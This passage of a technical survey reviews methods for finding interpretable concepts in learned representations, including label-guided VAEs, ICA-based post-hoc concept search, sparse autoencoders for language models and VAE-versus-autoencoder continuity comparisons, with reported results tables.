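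The researchers tested CLAP on MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, using binary labels they created from a few chosen factors, such as shape, size and colour. Its accuracy was above 0.99, and when the researchers varied its important latent variables one at a time, the variables appeared to match the chosen factors. On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP's accuracy was 0.903, compared with 0.898 for CCVAE, an earlier VAE-based classifier. CLAP had separate latent variables that the researchers interpreted as heart shape and lung shape, while single variables in CCVAE changed both.

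The X-ray result is encouraging but rests on visual inspection, because nobody knows the true factors. The independence assumption is also doubtful for X-rays. Among patients with the same disease, larger people tend to have larger hearts and larger lungs, so the two sizes are correlated. A model trained to find independent factors may instead learn something like "overall size" and "heart size relative to the lungs".

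### GlanceNets and concept leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have labelled and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) adds a VAE to this design. It defines concepts as interpretable if they are aligned with factors that people already understand. Alignment requires that the concepts are disentangled and that each one rises or falls steadily with its factor. For example, if a latent variable depends only on size but takes the values 3, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 4 for the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest, it is disentangled but not aligned, and a person would struggle to read it.

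In a GlanceNet, some latent variables are concepts and feed a linear classifier, while the others feed only the decoder. The prior has a separate Gaussian for each class, and labelled factors guide the concepts through the same kind of loss as in the study of few labels. Marconato and colleagues measured alignment with a version of DCI that uses a linear predictor.

The GlanceNets paper compares GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, with factor labels for between 1% and 100% of the training pictures. GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar accuracy in 14. With full labels on CelebA, the difference in alignment was almost 8 percentage points. Both methods aligned well on dSprites and MPI3D with 1% of the labels, though on dSprites that is almost 6,000 pictures. Neither method aligned well on CelebA with 1% of the labels, which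 is roughly 1,000 photographs.

Concept leakage occurs when a concept carries information about properties it is not supposed to represent. Marconato and colleagues repeated an experiment by Anita Mahinpei and colleagues on handwritten digits. They trained models on pictures of 4s and 5s only, with one concept for "4" and another for "5", then tried to use the two concepts to tell whether the other eight digits were even or odd. Neither concept should help with a 3 or an 8, so the accuracy should be 50%. They defined leakage as twice the distance from 50%, which makes it 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy.

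The concept bottleneck model had leakage of about 28%, which corresponds to 64% accuracy. Its "4" and "5" concepts therefore also reflected features of other digits. This makes explanations misleading, because a high value for "4" might affect a decision about an 8 for reasons unrelated to 4s.

GlanceNets deal with this by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. They reject a picture if its code is too far from the centre of every class, or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. Marconato and colleagues set the limits so that 95% of the training pictures pass.

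| Leakage | Concept bottleneck model | GlanceNet without rejection | GlanceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits other than 4 and 5 | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| dSprites with unfamiliar positions | 80% | 98% | negligible |

In the dSprites test, the object was in nearly the same position in every training picture, and the concepts were shape, size and rotation. The models then had to classify pictures by the object's position, which those concepts should not reveal.

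Without a step to reject unfamiliar pictures, the VAE's concepts leaked more than the bottleneck's, slightly more on the digits and much more on dSprites. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and the researchers gave each rejected picture a random label, which adds no leakage. An overall leakage of 2% therefore implies roughly 13% among the pictures it accepted. Rejection is still useful, since giving no explanation of an unfamiliar X-ray is safer than giving a wrong one. But it limits where people can use the concepts and does not make them purer. The VAE does supply the reconstruction error and class centres used in the rejection test.

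### CoLiDR: building concepts from latent variables

GlanceNets match each named concept with one factor. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *CoLiDR*, object that people's concepts often combine several simpler properties, some of which also belong to other concepts. For example, straight black hair shares its texture with straight blonde hair and its color with black beards.

CoLiDR passes a picture through a VAE and then combines the latent variables into concepts. Each latent variable zⱼ goes through its own small network aⱼ, and concept i is a weighted sum of the results:

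cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ(zⱼ) + constant.

In Sinha and colleagues' method, people label some of the concepts, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the labelled ones. Another module converts the concepts back into latent variables, with a penalty for any mismatch. Information passes through these steps in order, but Sinha and colleagues train them all together.

They compared classification accuracy on four datasets, including Animals with Attributes 2, which has photographs of 50 kinds of animal:

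| Model | dSprites | Shapes3D | CelebA | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.828 | 0.531 |
| GlanceNet (no rejection) | 0.931 | 0.915 | 0.814 | 0.517 |
| CoLiDR with plain VAE | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.821 | 0.515 |
| CoLiDR with β-VAE | 0.929 | 0.916 | 0.828 | 0.521 |

The differences are small, and the ordinary concept bottleneck did best on the animals. It also had a lower error rate on the animals' attributes, at 0.33 compared with 0.36 for CoLiDR and 0.44 for the GlanceNet. Sinha and colleagues say this is partly because VAEs disentangle such varied photographs poorly.

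CoLiDR did better on a test of which part of the image it uses for each concept. On CelebA, the researchers highlighted the pixels that most influenced each concept and measured their overlap with the correct region, where 1 is a perfect match. For simple concepts, the overlap was 0.74 for CoLiDR's two most important latent variables and 0.31 for the concept bottleneck. This supports the claim that CoLiDR relies on the pixels that show hair when it identifies a hair concept, but it does not establish that the latent variables behind "black hair" are separate factors such as colour and texture.

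Concept labels do not guarantee that CoLiDR's latent variables are disentangled. If the latent variables are a and b, CoLiDR can produce the concept "size" perfectly as 0.71a − 0.71b. An analyst would then conclude that size has two components, when the VAE has actually mixed size with position. CoLiDR's penalty on using many latent variables discourages such mixtures but does not rule them out. CLAP's class labels can act as the side variable of an identifiable VAE, although Sinha and colleagues criticize CLAP as unidentifiable because it has no labelled concepts. The case for identifiability is weaker for CoLiDR's own latent variables, because their prior is fixed and no labels apply to them directly.

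### Whether labels defeat the purpose

People turned to VAEs hoping to find concepts that nobody had labelled. If someone must first list the factors and label examples, the VAE seems to learn the user's concepts rather than discover new ones. This objection applies most strongly to supervised VAEs and GlanceNets. A radiologist who does not know which features of a scan matter cannot label them, even if the method needs only 100 examples. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not suit data that people cannot interpret.

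Advocates of adding labels point out that supposedly unsupervised work often relies on human judgment. Researchers train many VAEs, look at what each latent variable does, and keep the model that looks best. That choice uses human knowledge of the factors without recording it, so providing a hundred explicit labels may be a more honest way to use the same knowledge. A model trained with some labels can also apply the labelled concepts to unlabelled data, which is useful even if it doesn't discover new concepts.

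Pairs and side variables answer the objection better because they do not require anyone to name a concept. Someone can supply two frames of a video without knowing what changed between them, or a diagnosis without knowing which features of the X-ray it affects. But these methods rely on assumptions about how the factors vary, which are hard to check when the factors are unknown. If heart size and lung size always change together across diagnoses and across pairs, these methods have no more basis for separating them than a plain VAE does.

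## The case for finding concepts without a variational penalty

The methods so far all try to shape the latent variables during training. Other researchers take an existing encoder, which may have been trained without a KL penalty, and search its output for directions that match the factors. If the search works, it matters much less whether a VAE's axes line up with the factors, because an analyst could recover factors such as position and size from a code that mixes them.

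### Concepts as directions in an embedding

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out conditions under which such a search must succeed. The encoder, which can come from an autoencoder, a classifier or any other model, turns each picture into an embedding e, a list of K numbers. A concept is a direction m in this space, and a picture's score on the concept is the product m·e. If K directions form the rows of a matrix M, the product Me gives all K scores.

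In one example, an image classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Splitting the decision into contributions from concepts shows that "darkness" mattered. Most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures have dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned the correlation. An explanation whose directions mixed darkness with another property could have hidden its influence.

Write z for the list of true factors. A search method identifies them if it is certain to return directions with

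Me = PSz,

where P reorders the factors and S multiplies each by a constant. If the embedding of a heart is the mixed code (a, b), the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) give back position h and size s.

Such directions exist only if the embedding is an invertible linear mixture of the factors, e = Dz. Most of the maps behind the impossibility theorem are nonlinear, so this assumption rules them out and leaves only the matrix D unknown. Leemann and colleagues do not prove that trained encoders mix the factors linearly, but they note that explaining a single picture only requires the mixture to be linear near that picture.

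### Principal and independent components

Two classical methods can then find D, each under different conditions. PCA works if the factors are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, and the embedding stores them along perpendicular directions. Leemann and colleagues think the directions are unlikely to be perpendicular in practice. For example, if changing h moves the embedding along (1, 0) and changing s moves it along (0.5, 0.87), the directions are 60 degrees apart, and no set of perpendicular directions can separate the factors.

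ICA allows any invertible D, but it requires independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian. After rescaling leaves only a rotation unknown, ICA chooses the rotation that makes each coordinate as far from Gaussian as possible. This works because mixtures of independent variables are closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian. If h and s are uniform, each has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, while a and b each have −0.6. Rotating the coordinates from a and b toward h and s therefore makes them less Gaussian, and they are least Gaussian at h and s.

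A VAE's KL penalty hinders this search because it pulls the codes towards a Gaussian distribution. A plain autoencoder has no such penalty, so its codes may keep more of the non-Gaussian shape that ICA needs.

### When the factors depend on each other

Real factors are often correlated, like darkness and jack-o'-lanterns, and then neither PCA nor ICA is guaranteed to recover them. Leemann and colleagues propose two methods that use how factors change the pixels instead of how often their values occur together.

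*Disjoint mechanism analysis* assumes that, in any one picture, each factor changes a separate set of pixels. The colours of a bird's head and wings fit this assumption. The sets may differ between pictures, since the bird can move. *Independent mechanism analysis* makes a weaker assumption, also used in the work on decoder geometry, that the factors change the picture in orthogonal directions. The centre and width of a white bar both change the pixels at the bar's ends, so they violate the first assumption, but they satisfy the second.

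An analyst with only an encoder cannot see how the factors produce the pixels, so Leemann and colleagues also assume that the encoder's output is unaffected by any change to the picture that the factors could not have caused. The encoder's gradients then contain information about the generator. For each candidate concept, the method maps how much the concept's score rises as each pixel gets brighter. Gradient descent adjusts M until the maps of different concepts do not overlap (for disjoint mechanisms) or are orthogonal (for independent mechanisms).

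If the assumptions hold, non-overlapping maps identify the factors whatever their distribution, even if they are correlated or Gaussian. Any mixture of two factors would cover the pixels of both, so two different mixtures would overlap.

Orthogonal maps need an extra condition to identify the factors uniquely. Suppose the left and right halves of a sky brighten independently and equally strongly. Overall brightness and the contrast between the halves also change the picture in orthogonal directions, so the method could return those two factors instead. Leemann and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, between some two pictures, the strength of each factor's effect changes by a different ratio.

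Experiments on synthetic pictures with exact encoders tested both theorems. In one set, three bars changed colour and a fourth moved, all with equally strong effects. Only the search for disjoint maps recovered the factors, with a perfect DCI score. In the other set, a single bar changed colour, width and position, and only the search for orthogonal maps succeeded.

### Results on VAEs, a classifier and birds

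The more realistic tests used Shapes3D with pairs of factors made to correlate. Leemann and colleagues trained four kinds of VAE and compared each model's own axes with the directions that the four search methods found. These are the average DCI scores over five seeds when floor colour and background colour were correlated:

| VAE | Own axes | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
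|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Disjoint mechanism analysis did best in 11 of 12 combinations of a model and a pair of correlated factors. In the exception, FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56. Shapes3D meets the assumption only roughly. Leemann and colleagues suspect that the method often beat the search for orthogonal maps because its loss is easier to optimize.

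So these VAEs had often separated the factors better than was apparent from their axes. But every embedding in this comparison came from a VAE, so the comparison doesn't show whether a plain autoencoder would have worked as well.

The researchers trained a classifier with a six-dimensional embedding to sort Shapes3D pictures into eight classes. Classification pulls the embeddings into clusters, which makes their distribution far from Gaussian. With uncorrelated factors, ICA scored 0.65, compared with 0.29 for the network's own axes and 0.37 for disjoint mechanisms. Disjoint mechanisms led when two factors were strongly correlated, with scores of about 0.4. These scores are still low, and one likely reason is that the classes did not depend on floor colour or size, so encoding them would have done little to help classification.

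The last test used a standard image classifier, ResNet50, trained on photographs of 200 bird species. Leemann and colleagues extracted 30 concepts from its 512-dimensional embedding. One concept ranged from white birds to black birds and correlated with the human annotation "primary color: white". Disjoint mechanism analysis usually matched such annotations more closely than PCA or ICA did. But nobody knows the true factors of these photographs, and a concept that correlates with an annotation may also encode other attributes.

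### Agreement between runs and agreement with the factors

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that researchers had often treated as one:

- *Statistical identifiability* means that any two models that reach the lowest possible loss have the same embedding, up to a simple transformation and an error of at most ε.
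- *Structural identifiability* means that the embedding matches the true factors, again up to a simple transformation and an error ε.

If every training run ends with the mixed variables a and b, the result is statistically identifiable but structurally wrong. Researchers can test statistical identifiability without labels by training the model twice.

Nelson and colleagues' main theorem concerns embeddings that pass through a nonlinear decoder. Suppose the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and that all optimal models produce the same outputs. Two pictures whose outputs are a certain distance apart must then have codes about that distance apart in every model. Maps that preserve all distances are rotations, reflections and shifts, so the codes of two models can differ only by one of these, plus an error of

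ε = constant × √(2L + L²).

The bound loosens quickly. The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and already 0.46 when L is 0.1.

The theorem leaves a rotation undetermined, and ICA can find it if the codes are suitably non-Gaussian. A second theorem shows that ICA gives near-identical results on near-identical codes, up to order and sign. To recover the true factors, Nelson and colleagues further assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, and that the true generator, too, nearly preserves distances.

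Moving a white square across a black background meets the last condition because each step flips the same number of pixels. If the square's size also varies, larger squares flip more pixels per step, so distances are preserved only within bounds that depend on the range of sizes. Together, the conditions make the embedding almost a linear mixture of the factors, a property that Leemann and colleagues had to assume. Nelson and colleagues concede that the condition on distances is hard to test in practice.

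### A plain autoencoder followed by ICA

Nelson and colleagues tested how far ICA brings separate runs into agreement, using pairs of models with the same design but independent training. They measured the average distance between the two embeddings of the same input, relative to the size of the space. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, the distance was 0.197 when the variables were only reordered and flipped. The best possible rotation, computed with access to both models, reduced it to 0.109. Running ICA on each model separately reduced it to 0.145, closing 59% of that gap. ICA closed 40% of the gap for a pair of image classifiers and 25% for a pair of small language models. It therefore removes a good part of the disagreement between runs, but an analyst should still expect noticeably different concepts from a retrained model.

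Nelson and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to VAEs, comparing them with a plain autoencoder. They varied only the autoencoder's weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, and then applied ICA to its codes. They scored modularity, which, like DCI disentanglement, is high when each latent variable carries a single factor. The Falcor3D and Isaac3D datasets contain rendered images of a living room and a kitchen, respectively.

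| Modularity | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Plain autoencoder + ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The plain autoencoder is clearly worse than the VAEs without ICA, so the variational penalty helps align the axes with the factors. Applying ICA removes most of the VAEs' advantage, which is good evidence that a plain autoencoder's codes can contain the factors in nearly linear form.

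The comparison has several weak points. Nelson and colleagues took the VAE scores from an earlier paper instead of retraining those models. All the scores are for the best settings, which the researchers chose using factor labels. The VAEs still scored higher on compactness, averaging 0.55 and 0.59 compared with 0.40. Compactness is high when a factor is captured by only one latent variable, so an analyst using the autoencoder's concepts would more often find one factor divided among several. The factors in these datasets are also independent, as ICA requires. On the correlated data of Leemann and colleagues, ICA often made the concepts worse.

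Nelson and colleagues also tried ICA on a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changed the cells, but the images also differ between experimental plates for technical reasons. The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the plates and tested them on the rest, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.663 with the original embedding, 0.690 after rescaling with PCA, and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation in place of ICA gave 0.679, so the choice of axes mattered. The gains were small but occurred for all six genes. They suggest that ICA partly separated biological from technical variation, but the true factors are unknown, so this is an inference from classifier performance.

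### Sparse autoencoders

ICA can return at most as many directions as the embedding has dimensions. Researchers who study language models think this is too few, since a model's activations (the internal values it computes for each input) might represent many thousands of concepts with a few hundred or thousand numbers. They mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have more latent variables than the activations have dimensions but allow only a few to be active for any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) justify this design in *Position* by noting that a large body of text covers a huge number of concepts, but a single sentence involves very few.

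An SAE usually has a one-layer encoder and a linear decoder, so each latent variable adds its own fixed direction to the reconstruction. There are two common ways to keep most latent variables at 0. One adds a penalty on the sum of their absolute values:

loss = reconstruction error + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The other, called top-k, keeps the k largest latent variables for each input and sets the rest to 0.

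Unlike the Gaussian prior, a sparsity penalty depends on how the latent axes are rotated. If an input has the code (1, 0), rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes it to (0.71, 0.71), which has two active latent variables instead of one and raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41. The means' contribution to the VAE's KL penalty, ½(μ₁² + μ₂²), is 0.5 for both codes. An SAE's sparsity penalty therefore favors particular axes for a reason that does not depend on the noise levels or the decoder's geometry.

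Peng and colleagues list features from published SAEs for which the most strongly activating examples share an obvious theme, such as the Byzantine Empire or numbers between 10 and 20. They argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, which many people had hoped VAEs would do. SAEs have a poor record on concepts that people can already name. In one evaluation they describe, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations.

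The theory behind SAEs is also less settled than the examples suggest. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) object that nobody had defined how an SAE's features should relate to human concepts. They prove that, under certain conditions, a language model's final representation is approximately a linear mixture of the logarithms of concept probabilities. One condition is that the text almost completely determines which concepts are present. Many different unmixings fit the same representations, so a further constraint is necessary. They choose sparsity, as SAEs do, but apply it to the probabilities rather than their logarithms. A concept that is certainly present has probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so pushing the logarithms towards 0 would push the probabilities towards 1.

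Their concepts are also discrete, like tense or plurality. An SAE feature can vary in strength, but it is 0 for most inputs, whereas the continuous slider people wanted from a VAE would have a meaningful setting for every picture.

ICA and SAEs find related directions. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, observed that the directions in public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training does not optimize for this. They fitted ICA to the activations of three language models, including GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, which takes far less compute than training an SAE for every layer. ICA was competitive with public SAEs when a classifier could use only a few features to detect a concept. It did better on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a few features erases one concept and spares others. The perturbation result deserves less weight, because a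 2026 audit by David Chanin found that the test's standard setting does not track true quality on synthetic SAEs. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look, to help decide where an SAE is worth training.

### Adding the variational part to a sparse autoencoder

If sparsity and a VAE's noise each favour separate concepts, combining them might work better than either alone. Baker and Li (2025) tested this idea in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* and greatly extended the tests in a 2026 revision. They expected noise to turn each feature's value from a point into a region, which would push different features apart and organize the latent space.

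Their variational SAE computes a mean μ for every latent variable, adds Gaussian noise, keeps the k largest results, and decodes them. It uses the β-VAE loss. In the revision, they trained it on the activations of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, with 13 random seeds for each main setting. The SAE had 2,048 latent variables, 256 of which could be active at once.

The ordinary top-k SAE explained 0.900 of the variance in the activations. Adding noise and a very small KL weight (β = 0.0001) reduced this to 0.329. Removing the KL penalty recovered only 0.022 of the lost 0.571, or 3.9%, so the noise caused nearly all of the drop.

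Keeping only the k largest values makes an SAE sensitive to noise. With 2,048 latent variables, many have values close to the cutoff. Suppose the 256th largest is 0.5003 and the 257th is 0.5000. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to each, the two are almost equally likely to be kept. A gap this small is realistic. The smallest noise the design allowed, 0.05, was 80 to 540 times the gap that Baker and Li measured at the cutoff of a trained SAE. A small error in a value can therefore switch a latent variable on or off, so that the decoder adds one direction in place of another, when it would normally cause only a small error in the reconstruction.

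Baker and Li ran one model, whose noise started at a standard deviation of 0.22, twice on the same token (a word or part of a word). The two sets of active latent variables had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.109, which is the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Random choice would give 0.067. The runs therefore shared about 50 of their 256 active latent variables, compared with about 32 by chance. About 24% of the active latent variables had a mean of exactly 0, so noise alone had selected them. If an explanation listed the active concepts, most of the concepts on the list would change from one run to the next, even though the text and the model were the same.

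Reducing the noise helped but did not solve the problem. Lowering the initial standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.05 raised the variance explained from 0.25 to 0.75 and the overlap from 0.075 to 0.29. Choosing the largest values across a whole batch of tokens gave similar results.

Baker and Li also tried JumpReLU, which activates each latent variable when it exceeds its own learned threshold, rather than when it ranks among the top k. Noise then made the number of active latent variables range from 122 to 331, although the target was 256. Among models close to the target, the overlap stayed at about 0.71, while the variance explained ranged from 0.68 to 0.79, compared with 0.92 without noise. Unstable selection cannot explain that remaining loss. Noise in the values of the active latent variables probably contributes.

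Leaving out the noise does not fix the problems with the variational penalty. If σ is fixed at 1 and the model draws no samples, as in the code Baker and Li first released, the KL penalty reduces to ½Σμ², an ordinary penalty on large values. This penalty can even favour duplicate concepts. Replacing one latent variable of value 1 with two that share its decoder direction and have a value of 0.5 each gives the same reconstruction but lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5.

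### VAEase: a different place for the noise

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from another combination. It first explains why an ordinary VAE is a poor substitute for an SAE. A collapsed latent variable still passes noise of standard deviation 1 to the decoder. If the decoder is linear, this noise adds the squared length of that variable's decoder direction to the reconstruction error, so training shrinks the direction to 0. Because the decoder uses the same directions for every input, a latent variable that is off for some inputs tends to be off for all of them, and the model settles on one fixed set of active variables. An SAE, by contrast, can use different variables for a sentence about history and a sentence about arithmetic.

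Their model, VAEase, changes one step. Instead of z, the decoder receives

(1 − σ)z,

where σ is the encoder's noise level for that latent variable and that input. If σ is 1, the decoder receives exactly 0 and the noise does no harm. If σ is close to 0, the decoder receives almost all of z. Each input can then have its own set of active latent variables, with no value of k to choose.

Lu and colleagues proved that this works in an idealized case. Their proof assumes that the data lie on several smooth surfaces of different dimensions, and that the model has at least as many latent variables as the sum of those dimensions. As the decoder's assumed noise shrinks to 0, the best VAEase solutions reconstruct the data perfectly and use exactly as many active latent variables for each input as its surface has dimensions. An ordinary VAE tends to use as many as the sum of all the surfaces' dimensions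 for every input.

The experiments agree. For data on three four-dimensional planes, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 active latent variables, while an ordinary VAE used 13 for each plane and a top-k SAE used 10, 10 and 7. On about two million activations from a Pythia language model, the results were as follows:

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average number of active latent variables |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
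| SAE with absolute-value penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Top-k SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

These results are consistent with those of Baker and Li, because VAEase never ranks noisy values against each other, and its gate removes the noise from inactive latent variables before they reach the decoder. The variational approach can evidently produce sparse codes if the noise does not determine which latent variables are active. Baker and Li reach a similar view. They suggest either treating the on-off choice as a separate random variable or using a prior that gives each latent variable a substantial probability of being exactly 0.

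It is unknown whether VAEase produces better concepts. Lu and colleagues counted active latent variables, but a code with 22 active variables is easier to read than one with 88 only if each variable means something. They also did not study how to interpret language models.

Baker and Li tested only one small model, one layer, one dictionary size and one sparsity level. Within that setting the result is reliable, because the variance explained differed by only a few thousandths between seeds. The explanation gives some reason to expect the same failure in larger SAEs, where more latent variables would fall near the cutoff, but a test on a one-layer model cannot show how large the effect would be in a large language model. The result is weak evidence about the VAEs that researchers train on pictures, which have perhaps ten latent variables and pass all of them to the decoder. Noise in those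 models can make a value less precise, but it cannot swap one concept for another.

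## Whether the latent space is more continuous than a plain autoencoder's

Noise that scrambles a sparse autoencoder's active concepts may be useful in an ordinary VAE because it can smooth the decoder. Whether this makes the latent space more continuous than a plain autoencoder's depends on whether one tests smooth decoding, smooth encoding or coverage.

### How noise smooths a decoder

Suppose a dataset contains two equally common pictures, and the encoder gives them means of −1 and 1 on a single latent variable, with noise of standard deviation σ. When the decoder receives a code z, it cannot be sure which picture the code came from. The output with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average of the two pictures, in which the second picture has weight

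1/(1 + e^(−2z/σ²)).

If σ = 0.5, this weight rises from 10% to 90% as z moves from −0.27 to 0.27, so the decoder's output changes gradually from one picture to the other. If σ = 0.1, the same change happens between −0.011 and 0.011, which is almost a jump. A plain autoencoder's decoder receives only the codes −1 and 1 in training, so a gradual change and a sudden jump between them have the same loss.

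Noise therefore smooths the decoder only if the posteriors of different pictures come close to overlapping. Without the KL penalty, the encoder could move the means to −100 and 100, so far apart that the noise would make no practical difference.

Smooth decoding also doesn't guarantee that the latent space covers intermediate pictures. At z = 0, the decoder in this example outputs an equal blend of the two pictures. If one shows a heart on the left and the other a heart on the right, the blend shows two faint hearts rather than one in the middle. The decoder outputs a heart in the middle only if the training data contain such pictures and the encoder places them between the other two.

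### Replacing the noise with a penalty

Because noise adds more to the reconstruction error where the decoder is steeper, it acts as a penalty on steepness. Ghosh and colleagues asked whether an explicit penalty could do the same job, and trained deterministic autoencoders with the loss

reconstruction error + β × ½‖z‖² + λ × decoder penalty.

If the noise level is the same for every picture, the KL penalty reduces to ½‖z‖² plus a constant. The ½‖z‖² term sets a scale for the codes, as the KL penalty does in a VAE.

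Ghosh and colleagues tried three ways to regularize the decoder. One penalizes large weights, and another penalizes the decoder's gradient with respect to the code. The third, spectral normalization, divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that the matrix cannot increase the distance between two points. They also trained a version with only the code-size penalty, a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, and a VAE with a fixed noise level. All the models had the same architecture.

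To score the pictures, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures. A pretrained image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a list of features. If the features of the two sets have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, the score is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

A lower score is better, and the score is 0 if the means and covariances match. Blurred pictures, missing kinds of picture and impossible pictures can all raise it.

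### Pictures halfway between two codes

Ghosh and colleagues tested interpolation by encoding random pairs of held-out pictures, decoding the midpoint of an arc between each pair of codes, and comparing the results with real test pictures. They used CelebA, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In each cell below, the first number is the FID of ordinary reconstructions and the second is the FID of the midpoints.

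| Model | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 39.1 → 44.5 | 57.9 → 88.6 | 18.3 → 18.2 |
| VAE with fixed noise | 40.4 → 45.0 | 37.7 → 69.7 | 15.2 → 25.1 |
| Plain autoencoder | 40.8 → 50.9 | 30.5 → 61.6 | 13.0 → 17.1 |
| Code-size penalty only | 40.2 → 43.7 | 29.1 → 63.3 | 11.7 → 14.7 |
| Code-size penalty and spectral normalization | 36.0 → 39.5 | 27.6 → 63.6 | 15.7 → 15.2 |

The VAE's midpoint FID is better than the plain autoencoder's on CelebA, slightly worse on MNIST and much worse on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 result probably reflects blur more than the space between codes, since the VAE's reconstructions were already much worse. From reconstructions to midpoints, FID rises by about 31 for both models on CIFAR-10. On CelebA it rises by 5 for the VAE and 10 for the plain autoencoder, and on MNIST it doesn't rise for the VAE but rises by 4 for the plain autoencoder.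 Differences in FID are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the VAE has somewhat better coverage on CelebA and MNIST and no advantage on CIFAR-10.

This advantage does not seem to require noise. On CelebA, penalizing code size alone lowered the midpoint score from 50.9 to 43.7, slightly better than the VAE's. Penalizing the decoder's weights without limiting code size gave a score of 56.2, worse than the plain autoencoder's. Ghosh and colleagues report one score per model, with no spread across training runs, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

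Interpolation FID is also a poor test of smoothness. A decoder that showed the first picture until the midpoint and then jumped to the second would have an excellent FID, because all its midpoints would be good reconstructions. Ghosh and colleagues did look at the pictures along each path and judged the transitions of their regularized models smoother than the VAE's, but this is a visual impression from a few examples.

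The difference was larger with molecules. The Grammar VAE encodes a molecule as a sequence of grammar rules. In a search of its latent space for molecules with a desired chemical property, only 28% of the decoded candidates were valid molecules, compared with 72% for a deterministic version and 76% for a version with fixed noise. Since the fixed-noise version did at least as well as the deterministic one, noise itself was not the problem. The ordinary VAE differs from the fixed-noise version by learning a separate noise level for each input.

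### Random samples

Another common reason for expecting VAEs to have better coverage is that anyone can draw a code from the prior and decode it. A plain autoencoder has no prior, so Ghosh and colleagues fitted either a single Gaussian or a mixture of ten Gaussians to its codes after training. For the VAE, they used the prior as the single Gaussian.

| FID of random samples | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
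|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, single Gaussian | 48.1 | 106.4 | 19.2 |
| VAE, mixture | 45.5 | 103.8 | 17.7 |
| Plain autoencoder, single Gaussian | 127.9 | 84.7 | 58.7 |
| Plain autoencoder, mixture | 45.1 | 76.5 | 10.7 |

With a single Gaussian, the plain autoencoder fails on CelebA and MNIST, although it beats the VAE on CIFAR-10. With the mixture, it matches or beats the VAE on every dataset. But a mixture improves samples by avoiding the empty regions of the latent space, which an analyst may still have to cross when moving a slider from one picture's code towards another's. The mixture results are therefore weak evidence about continuity.

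*Variational Autoencoders Without the Variation* (Daly, Fieldsend and Tabor, 2022) compared plain autoencoders with VAEs across several network widths and numbers of latent variables. The plain autoencoders generated very poor images from codes sampled from a standard Gaussian, with FIDs between 282 and 427 in the main comparison. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each latent variable to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch, lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 282 to 94, better than the VAE's 100, while the reconstructions stayed the same. This suggests that much of the failure came from the scale of the codes rather than from their being scattered.

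With a fitted mixture and the best number of latent variables for each model, the winner depended on the network's width. These are FIDs on CelebA, where the width is the number of filters in the first layer:

| Width | Plain autoencoder | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.6 | 48.0 |
| 64 | 45.8 | 43.2 |
| 128 | 39.1 | 42.9 |

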